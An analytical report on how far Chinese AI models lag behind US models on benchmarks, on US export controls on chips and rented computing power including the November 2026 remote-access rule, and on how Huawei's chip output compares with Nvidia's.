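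A difference this large may still be consistent with a cyber lag of four to seven months, because American models have improved at hacking so quickly. There were also few tests, and CAISI calls the results preliminary. They don't show that Kimi K3 is equally far behind in other areas.

They also don't show that it is harmless. AISI judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once given initial access, although the simulated network in the test had no active defenders. By late October the newer GLM-5.3 could do more. Epoch AI found that it could turn Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working one-click attacks, for about $1,000 each.

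### Public and private tests

Estimates of the lag depend heavily on whether developers could see the tests in advance. Håvard Tveit Ihle finds a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and thinks this is probably because their makers work harder to raise their scores on public ones. Semafor compares public tests to take-home exams, where cheating is fairly easy.

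By DeepSeek's own figures, for example, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old at the time, but CAISI found it eight months behind. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, it scored 90 percent to GPT-5.5's 96. But it scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78 on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, and 46 percent to 79 on the private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles.

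DeepSeek may have trained its model to pass the public tests, but two other things could also explain the difference. Several of the public tests are too easy to separate good models. In one mathematics competition, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100, so the test could hardly have shown a large gap even if there was one. The private tests may also measure skills that Chinese models are worse at. CAISI built one of its cyber benchmarks from 285 challenges on a university's hacking platform, and it doesn't count that benchmark among its unseen tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro still scored only 32 percent on it, compared with 71 for GPT-5.5, so the secrecy of the private tests can't explain the whole difference.

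CAISI got similar results in an earlier evaluation, in late 2025, of Kimi K2 Thinking, which it judged the best Chinese model at the time. The model scored 93 percent on a mathematics competition, slightly more than GPT-5, but only 40 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, where GPT-5 scored 74 percent. A developer could honestly describe such a model as level with the frontier or far behind it, depending on the field.

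Critics object that nobody outside CAISI can check its private test sets. When CAISI published the DeepSeek result, it had not yet described PortBench in detail, though it promised to do so. CAISI also belongs to the Commerce Department, which administers the chip controls and wants to show that they are working, so a finding that China is well behind is convenient for the department.

To reduce the risk of bias, CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score to check that it was running the model correctly. Epoch's index also puts DeepSeek V4 Pro at about the level of GPT-5, which is perhaps the best reason to trust CAISI's eight-month estimate. But the estimate is for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which wasn't necessarily the best Chinese model at the time. Epoch scores Kimi K2.6, released the same week, almost two points higher.

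### Test set-ups and unreleased models

Two laboratories can run the same model on the same benchmark and get different scores, because performance on long tasks depends on the instructions, tools and token limit the model is given. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a version of the software repair test, tend to be lower than other people's for such reasons. It applies the same token limits to every model, which puts models that need many tokens at a disadvantage. If Kimi K3 uses as many tokens as Semafor reports, it will look weaker under a tight limit than in Moonshot's own tests.

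In the cyber tests of Kimi K3, CAISI ran the American models with their safeguards off so that refusals would not lower their scores. This is the right choice for comparing what the two countries can build. But an ordinary hacker would use the public versions of the American models, which have their safeguards on, and could remove any safeguards from an open model after downloading it. For the hacker, the gap is smaller than 44 percentage points, and the weaker Chinese model may be more useful for some tasks.

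Epoch AI thinks its estimate may be too low, partly because leading closed labs sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons, and a model without enough public results gets no ECI score. For example, Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview, or an early version of it, from 24 February 2026, and selected partners had access from 7 April. scaling01 estimates its ECI score at 161, with a range of 158 to 166.

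Including Mythos would not have changed Kimi K3's lag, which depends on when American models first passed 157 points. GPT-5.4 Pro had already done that in March. Unreleased models affect the estimate only if they were the first to pass the level the Chinese model has now reached. They have a larger effect on how far ahead the United States is in points. scaling01 suspects that by July 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had much stronger unreleased models, and that this is partly why Kimi K3 looked close to the frontier. He also guesses that the American lead is about another month longer than it appears because American labs spend longer on safety testing. Both suggestions are plausible, but he had no direct evidence for either.

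### Whether the gap is closing

The usual measure of the lag is how long ago American models were at the level Chinese models have reached now. scaling01 calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is how long Chinese models will take to reach the present American level. The two are equal only if both countries improve at the same speed, so a lag of five months doesn't mean that China will reach today's American level in five months. scaling01 extended the Chinese trend on the ECI and expected a Chinese model to match Mythos Preview in March 2027, about 11 months after Anthropic gave it to partners. Given the uncertainty in the trend, the wait could be anywhere from about nine to 14 months.

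Which country is gaining depends on the index. On the ECI, American models have improved faster, so scaling01's trend lines never cross. On the Artificial Analysis index, the Chinese line overtakes the American one in late 2027. Both forecasts extrapolate from a small number of models and assume no change in chip supply, the use of distillation or how fast American labs release models. The ECI forecast deserves more weight because the index covers a wider range of abilities, but neither forecast is strong evidence about 2027.

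By December 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 47. In June, according to yaroslavvb, the best American model scored 60 and the best open one, GLM-5.2, scored 51. The American lead appears to have doubled in six months, from 9 points to 18.

However, the two pairs of scores almost certainly come from different versions of the index. Kimi K3 was clearly ahead of GLM-5.2 in July, and its successor is unlikely to have scored four points below GLM-5.2's old score unless Artificial Analysis had made the tests harder. The June scores are from version 4.1 and can't be compared directly with scores from a later version. The 18-point gap does show that Kimi K3.1 Pro was well behind Fable 5.2 in December. Converting that gap into months would require scores for older American models on the same version, to find out when one first reached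 47.

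## American limits on chips and rented computing power

American rules kept Chinese labs from buying the best AI chips, but the labs have stayed within several months of the frontier, partly by renting those chips in other countries. In November 2026 the United States moved to stop these rentals, so the second premise, that Chinese labs can get enough compute, looks less certain than it did when Moonshot released Kimi K3.

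### Which chips need a licence

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts AI chips mainly by their total processing performance, or TPP. As an article in the National Law Review (2026) explains, the figure comes from the manufacturer's stated top speed. Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total, and BIS counts each such step as two operations:

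TPP = 2 × multiply-and-add steps per second (in trillions) × bit length

The bit length is the number of binary digits used to store each number. Nvidia's H100, for years the standard chip for training, performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, counting each combined multiplication and addition as two operations. Its TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The chip is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same.

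TPP measures only a chip's arithmetic performance. It leaves out memory speed, which often limits how fast a chip can generate answers for users, and the speed of the chip's links to other chips, which matters when thousands of them train one model.

The first rule, in October 2022, required a licence for any chip that scored at least 4,800 on essentially the same measure as TPP and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, with a TPP of 4,992, met both conditions. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for China, which were as fast at AI arithmetic as the A100 and H100 but had slower links to other chips.

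A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the link test, so these chips needed licences too. It also set lower limits for chips with a high TPP for their size, to stop buyers from getting the same computing power by combining many small chips. Most chips with a TPP below 2,400 could still be exported to China without a licence, and Nvidia's next chip for the Chinese market, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368.

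### The H20 and the H200

The H20 had only 15 percent of the H100's TPP, but its memory was faster, which made it a good chip for inference. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. The administration reversed course in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China in return for licences.

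The H200 was a much larger concession, since it has the same TPP as the H100 and nearly seven times that of the H20. President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow its sale. In January, BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) set out case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. Until then, BIS had presumed that it would refuse such applications, according to its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The new policy applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000, which just includes the MI325X at 20,919 but excludes Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200 at 36,000.

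The concession came with conditions. According to the Federal Register, a company may ship to China and Macau at most half as many units of a chip as it ships to American customers. The Chinese buyer also has to screen its users so that it doesn't rent the chips to anyone who couldn't have bought them. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that Washington at the same time raised tariffs on chips in the same performance range.

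Few H200s reached China, and an official statement in July 2026 described exports as "minimal". This was partly because Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, and officials discouraged companies from buying that chip and later the H200. The low sales are therefore weak evidence of how strict American licensing was. Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia's B300 abroad, a better option with more than three times the TPP of an H200.

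### Renting and smuggling

The rental gap came from the wording of the rules. Since 2023, a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to another country. BIS confirmed this in guidance of May 2026 (Wise, 2026, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements*). But a Chinese company that rents a chip never receives it. The company sends its data to a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and gets the results back. According to WilmerHale, BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export rules.

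BIS could have attached conditions to its chip licences to stop this. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks BIS didn't do so because officials didn't yet regard remote access as an imminent threat. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS clearer powers.

TechSpot, citing the Financial Times, reports that Alibaba and ByteDance used the gap to move training jobs to countries such as Singapore and Malaysia after Washington tightened its controls in April 2025. The Carnegie Endowment concludes that both companies seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Chinese cloud companies were themselves expanding in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

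The best available estimate of China's use of foreign data centres comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours strict chip controls. It expected them to supply about 24 percent of China's total compute by the end of 2026 and 31 percent by the end of 2027. Three-quarters of these data centres were in Southeast Asia. iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026), a Brazilian news article, reports these figures and the institute's warning that the quantity is hard to measure. Cloud companies rarely name their customers, and Chinese companies disclose very little. If labs train on rented chips and use weaker ones at home for other work, the foreign compute could be disproportionately important.

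Nvidia's sales figures for Singapore are a poorer guide because they don't show where the chips ended up or who used them. Asia Times (2026) reports that about a fifth of Nvidia's $215.9 billion revenue in the year to January 2026, or roughly $43 billion, came from Singapore. *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a Financial Times story carried by CNA, puts the 2025 sales of Nvidia's Singapore subsidiary at $104 billion, including some sales from Taiwan and China.

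Smuggling is even harder to measure. Someone in a third country buys the chips legally and resells them to a buyer in China, usually through intermediaries. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. Some individual cases have come to light. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* mentions B300 chips in a data centre used by China Telecom, a state-owned phone company.

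### Megaspeed and Nvidia

The best-known case involves Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore that leased computing power to Chinese companies. Authorities in the United States and Singapore are investigating whether it also diverted Nvidia chips to China. In late November BIS put Megaspeed and six related entities in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on its trade blacklist, according to The Straits Times' *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026). Malaysia then told its data centres not to host or serve any of the seven.

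The smuggling allegations involving Megaspeed are unproven, and they don't establish that Nvidia broke any export rule.

The scandal made it awkward for the administration to leave the rental gap open, but it probably didn't prompt the new rule. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported by 12 November that the text was nearly ready, and the House had passed its bill on the subject ten months earlier.

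### The November 2026 rule

BIS issued the measure as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. It has been in force since 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The same requirement applies to access by companies from Macau and from more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran.

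Dividing 12,000,000 by the H100's 15,832 gives 757.96, so a data centre crosses the threshold with its 758th H100. It takes fewer of the newer chips:

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The threshold, equivalent to 758 H100s, is low for an AI company. DeepSeek reported training V3, the model on which it built R1, on 2,048 H800s, which have the same total processing performance as H100s. Toyo Keizai's *中国依存"が裏目に出た東南アジアのAIデータセンター* reports that an analyst at S&P Global Ratings put the threshold at about one megawatt of electricity and said that most data centres would exceed it. His conversion looks right, since 758 H100s fill 95 servers that draw up to about 10 kilowatts each.

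An operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a large cluster into small ones, because BIS adds up the compute of linked data centres, including sites that share workloads only over a network. A Chinese company can't rent through a foreign subsidiary either. BIS treats a Singapore firm as Chinese, for example, if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule also covers customers from other countries that train models for Chinese companies.

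Chip sellers must do much of the checking, including finding out how a data centre screens its customers and who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt first. The rule can also apply to chips already in place. An operator needs permission if it later starts renting them to Chinese customers above the threshold, according to another article in the National Law Review (2026).

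A separate provision aimed at smuggling now requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. Buyers whose ultimate parent company is American are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments every month. The Commerce Department may add countries to the list. It also says it could restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

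Operators that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) gives the deadline as 17 February 2027, based on guidance BIS published on 1 December. BIS will judge each application individually, so the rule is not a ban, and its effect will depend on how many licences BIS grants.

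The same document repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025. That rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, sorted countries into tiers with different limits, and controlled the export of some model weights. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the rule was meant to supply trusted buyers while keeping the most advanced AI from hostile ones. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so the repeal changed little in practice. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) warns companies that the older restrictions on particular countries and uses still apply. The new rule is stricter than the Diffusion Rule in at least one respect, because the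 Diffusion Rule let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, equal to about 1,700 H100s and more than twice the new threshold.

The rule still has gaps. It doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, where the Carnegie Endowment thinks Chinese companies probably rent chips too, though less often because American intelligence agencies can watch them more easily there. It also exempts systems that only recommend products or posts. On a plain reading, it would let a Chinese lab rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators, which would be of little use for training one large model but could help the lab serve users.

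The rule's legal basis may be weak too. WilmerHale notes that BIS had backed the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because the agency believed it needed a new law to regulate remote access. BIS now says that its 2023 rule already required a licence when a Chinese company remotely used more than 50 percent of a data centre's capacity, which would make some past rentals illegal. Nvidia may have foreseen this risk, since it told data centre operators earlier in November that 51 percent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies.

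### The first signs of effect

The clearest immediate effect was on shipments. Three people told the Financial Times that Nvidia had told manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro to stop sending its servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The news came in the same week as Huang's return, according to Bonifacic's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia* (2026). Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) calls the halt temporary, but the Financial Times's sources didn't know whether it was. Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply, and one cloud executive complained that nobody knew how to apply for a licence.

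Lenders also became cautious. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company, had planned to lease computing power to ByteDance, but some of its bankers stopped issuing about $500 million in credit, and ByteDance might drop the deal.

The evidence that the rule has delayed Chinese models is weaker. According to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to American companies' safeguards against distillation, and thought the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. This forecast comes from a single anonymous source, was made within days of the rule taking effect, and doesn't explain why the model was already late.

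Moonshot is more exposed because it rents the compute for training its models and prefers foreign providers. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the company expected these six-month intervals to grow to 12 months or more if it lost all its foreign compute, and that data centres in China couldn't make up the difference. In that case, Kimi K4 might arrive around mid-2027. But Moonshot hasn't lost all access, and some operators may get licences. It has also been looking for compute in Europe, where the licence requirement for the five countries doesn't apply, although the 12 million TPP threshold does.

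Bloomberg's report of idle capacity in Asia relies on Ronit Jain, the head of Liquid Compute, a New York start-up building an exchange for computing power. He said that cloud companies with Chinese customers had excess capacity and were trying to sell it to American buyers. Jain has a commercial interest in drawing attention to the market. His company's index put the price of renting a B300 at $7.72 an hour at the end of October and $7.19 in late November, a fall of 7 percent. Prices had started falling during October, before BIS published the rule, and were still 58 percent higher than a year earlier. Jain's account is plausible, but the price data can't show how much of the fall the rule caused.

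Analysts expected the effect of US chip curbs on builders in Malaysia to be manageable because most of their clients are American cloud companies, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026). But Chinese labs will still lose capacity if American companies take it over.

### The case for and against the controls

The best evidence that the controls constrain Chinese companies is the trouble they have taken to get around them. If Chinese chips were good enough, Alibaba and ByteDance would have had little reason to train their models in Malaysia. The Financial Times reports that leading Chinese labs still rely heavily on Nvidia chips for their flagship models, particularly in the early stages of training. Kyle Chan told VOA that he expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, now that Chinese labs are losing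 the ability to rent computing power abroad.

On average, Chinese models were no further behind in 2026 than in earlier years, so the controls have not visibly increased the American lead. Supporters can reply that the lag would have been shorter without the controls, and that the controls had little chance to work while anyone could rent the restricted chips. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, writes that Chinese firms dominated the rental market in Southeast Asia. Because of this rental access, the past lag is a poor test of what tighter controls could do, and the lag in 2027 and 2028 will be a better one.

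Jensen Huang has long argued that selling chips to China keeps its companies dependent on American technology, while refusing to sell gives them a reason to develop alternatives. Some evidence supports his second claim. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its chips, and one of Reuters's sources said Moonshot planned to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their chips. Companies that had been content to rent computing power from Nvidia's customers now have to consider domestic chips seriously.

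But Beijing weakened the first half when it discouraged purchases of the H20 and H200. It was trying to reduce China's dependence on Nvidia even when Washington was willing to sell, so it would probably have supported Chinese chipmakers without American controls. The controls may have made that policy easier to carry out, because companies with no alternative to Chinese chips need less persuading to buy them.

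Nvidia has lost revenue, as its $4.5 billion charge for the H20 shows, but its total revenue still grew by 65 percent in the year to January 2026, when it could sell few of its advanced chips directly to China. Some of that growth came from data centres that served Chinese customers, so the new rule could cost Nvidia more than the earlier ones did. Even so, it should be able to sell most of those chips elsewhere as long as other customers want all it can make. Countries that built data centres for Chinese customers may have more to lose. In Malaysia, for example, data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 percent of the investment that the country approved in the first nine months of 2026.

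Chan expects China's models to fall further behind at first, but expects the controls to make its AI industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. Paul Triolo, a consultant who also spoke to VOA, calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. Unless AI systems start speeding up their own development before then, Chinese labs would have time to recover and would no longer need American chips.

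## Chinese-made chips and the computing power China has

Chinese labs that can no longer rent Nvidia chips abroad will have to rely more on Chinese ones, which are weaker and in short supply. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's main bottleneck is fast memory, which Chinese companies have only begun to make in quantity.

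### Making an AI chip

Chinese companies including Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon design AI chips. Their first difficulty is fabrication, where a factory uses light to print circuits onto a silicon wafer. ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, while older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nanometres. The first Trump administration blocked sales of EUV machines to China, as Chan told the House committee. The Biden administration restricted other advanced chipmaking tools in 2022 and 2023, and the Netherlands and Japan, where several of the main toolmakers are based, added their own controls in 2023.

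SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, prints fine circuits with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines by exposing the same layer several times with different patterns. This is slow, and every extra step can introduce an error. SMIC's best process in mass production, called N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030.

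Defects are a bigger problem for AI chips than for phone chips because AI chips are larger. If defects occur at random, the share of dies (individual pieces of silicon) without any is

share without defects = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, a process that produces working 137 mm² phone dies 70 percent of the time would do so only 12 percent of the time for 800 mm² dies. This is probably why Huawei used smaller dies in its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950. The 950 has two dies of about 400 mm², while its predecessor, the 910C, had two of about 665 mm², many of which reportedly came from TSMC. At the defect rate in Epoch's example, the change would raise the share of working dies from 18 to 35 percent. SMIC is also slower than TSMC. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn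 a wafer into finished Ascend chips, compared with three months for similar processes at TSMC.

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory dies placed right next to the processor. A model has to read its weights from memory repeatedly as it writes an answer, so slow memory leaves the processor idle much of the time. The United States restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024, but by then Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is one or two generations behind in HBM, according to Lupa.cz's *Opačný efekt sankcí, Čína vytvořila vlastní AI čipy a podíl Nvidie klesá*.

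Huawei designed the Ascend 950 around this shortage. One version, the 950PR, has slower memory, probably similar to the kind used in phones. Huawei intends this chip for reading users' requests, where arithmetic speed matters more than memory speed. The other version, the 950DT, has fast memory for writing answers and for training.

Memory seems to be a tighter limit than advanced fabrication for now. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that SMIC alone would be able to process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of that year and 60,000 in 2026, of which Ascend chips would need at most 20,000. Huawei also decided to make about half of its 2026 chips without HBM. Chan thinks advanced fabrication is the tightest limit, and cites a plan to raise output from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000, though these are probably monthly figures.

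China is stronger in packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one device, because its companies have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades. Huawei plans to use this skill to make up for SMIC's lower density by stacking processor dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. American export controls don't cover most of the bonding machines this requires. But the first Ascend chip with stacked processors isn't due until 2030, and Nvidia reportedly plans to stack denser dies in 2028.

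Chinese companies are also trying to replace the foreign tools. SMIC has begun testing a Chinese DUV machine from a company linked to Huawei, and a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine. Chan thinks commercial use of the prototype is likely years away.

Even a good chip needs software that can make full use of it. Nvidia's CUDA has long been the standard for AI developers, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Huawei's Ascend chips, found that the Ascend edition of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, supports only some of the features that work on Nvidia chips. The supported features vary by version.

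### Huawei's chips compared with Nvidia's

The Ascend 950 has a total processing performance of 8,000, about half that of Nvidia's H100 from 2022 and less than a sixth of the B300's. The gap is smaller in memory speed, where the 950DT reaches half the B300's. If the 950DT costs half as much, as Epoch AI assumes, the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar.

Huawei has announced plans for chips through 2029. The chip figures below come from Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* and a Russian trade article, *Huawei становится китайской Nvidia* (2026). A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.

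| Chip | Available | Speed on 8-bit numbers (petaflops) | Memory speed (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Nvidia B200 | Late 2024 | 4.5 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Second half of 2026 | 17.5 | 22 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1 | 4 |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 2 | 9.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 970 | Late 2028 | 4 | 14.4 |
| Huawei Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7.2 | 38.4 |

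If Huawei keeps to this schedule, the Ascend 970 will come close to the B200's arithmetic speed four years after the B200 came out. The Ascend 980 would have faster memory than Rubin, but it is due about three years after Rubin, when Nvidia will have newer chips.

Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's advantage in speed per chip will grow from about 7 times in 2026 to 17.5 times in 2027. The 2027 figure may be too high, because Huawei has brought its 960DT chip forward to the first quarter of 2027 and Nvidia's next chip, Rubin Ultra, has reportedly slipped to 2028. The gap would then be nearly ninefold in 4-bit calculations, with Rubin at 35 petaflops and the 960DT expected to reach 4.

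The difference in output is larger still. Epoch AI's median estimates for 2026 are 1.5 million Huawei Ascend chips and 5.9 million Nvidia chips. To add up different chips, Epoch converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total arithmetic speed. By this measure, Huawei's chips come to 880,000 and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei's total is 3.8 percent of Nvidia's. Using the high end of Epoch's uncertainty range for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia raises that figure to only 6 percent.

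About 510,000 of these Ascend chips use foreign memory. Most are 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM. Another 750,000 have the slower memory, and only 240,000 have HBM made in China. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output would stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. That figure is too low as a forecast because it leaves out smuggled HBM and any further chips with slower memory.

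Epoch AI splits the gap in this scenario into two factors, the amount of usable HBM and the computing power each company pairs with a gigabyte of it:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200
2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

China's memory production should grow quickly, but Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's, so the total gap between the two companies only halves. Epoch calculates that even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than Nvidia is making in 2026.

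Huawei is nevertheless taking over much of the Chinese market. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of it before 2023. The market research firm IDC now puts Nvidia's share at 34 percent and Huawei's at 28, according to Lupa.cz. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, claims that Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China, but Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* notes that there are no sales figures to support this.

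### Linking many weaker chips

Developers divide a large model among many chips, which constantly exchange intermediate results. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, over five times as many chips as the 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. By the conversion rates in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the Huawei system has about as much computing power as 295 H100s, and a rack of Nvidia B200s about as much as 180.

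Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in late 2026, connects up to 8,192 chips. At that size, Huawei can't give every chip a full-speed connection to every other, so data crossing the system has to share links and may be delayed. The system works best if software keeps most data transfers between neighbouring chips.

Mixture-of-experts models, a common design, suit systems that link many chips fairly well. Each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, called experts. Spreading the experts over more chips gives each chip less to store and compute, and the messages between chips are small. Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best with Nvidia in large systems, but Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to tell how well its systems perform.

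Huawei's 910B and 910C chips need more electricity than Nvidia's chips for the same amount of computing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that uses them. It has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Servers with actual H100s need up to about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. A rack of 72 B200s, which are Nvidia's Blackwell chips, draws roughly 120 kilowatts, or 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, about a third of Horinger's figure. Huawei's newer Ascend systems may be more efficient.

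### How much computing power each country has

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, including Chinese-made chips. The American total is therefore about seven times the Chinese one. These figures count chips by location, so China's share excludes the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

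ChinaTalk tried to count everything Chinese companies could use as of April 2026:

| Source of compute | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
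| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

China's total, including rented chips, is about 14 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. Without rented chips, China has 1.8 million, or 9 percent, which is close to Epoch AI's figure. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on the computing power Chinese companies need to train and serve their models, was also roughly 2.8 million.

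Chinese officials give a similar number. A reader commenting on the ChinaTalk article cites a government speech that put China's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals the computing power of about 1.6 million H100s.

The figures for smuggled and rented chips are the least certain. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, almost 50 percent higher than ChinaTalk's, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Rented chips make up over a third of ChinaTalk's total, while the Institute for Progress expected a share of 24 percent at the end of 2026. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. That seems wrong, since the chips in a training run mainly exchange data with each other, and Alibaba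 and ByteDance appear to have trained their best models in Southeast Asia. Losing access to rented chips would therefore hurt Chinese companies more than ChinaTalk's reasoning implies.

The American lead is still growing, and Nvidia accounts for only part of it. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than twice Huawei's expected output for the whole year.

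American export policy could change the balance of computing power faster than Chinese factories can. The Council on Foreign Relations, which opposes looser controls, considered a scenario in which the United States exports three million H200s to China in 2026. Those chips would provide three million H100-equivalents, more than ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute China had in April.

### DeepSeek V4 and Huawei's chips

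Whether Chinese labs could do without Nvidia depends mainly on training. A model can answer users on a fairly small group of chips, and a fault may interrupt only one answer. But in a large training run, thousands of chips have to stay synchronized for weeks, and a fault in one can stop the whole run.

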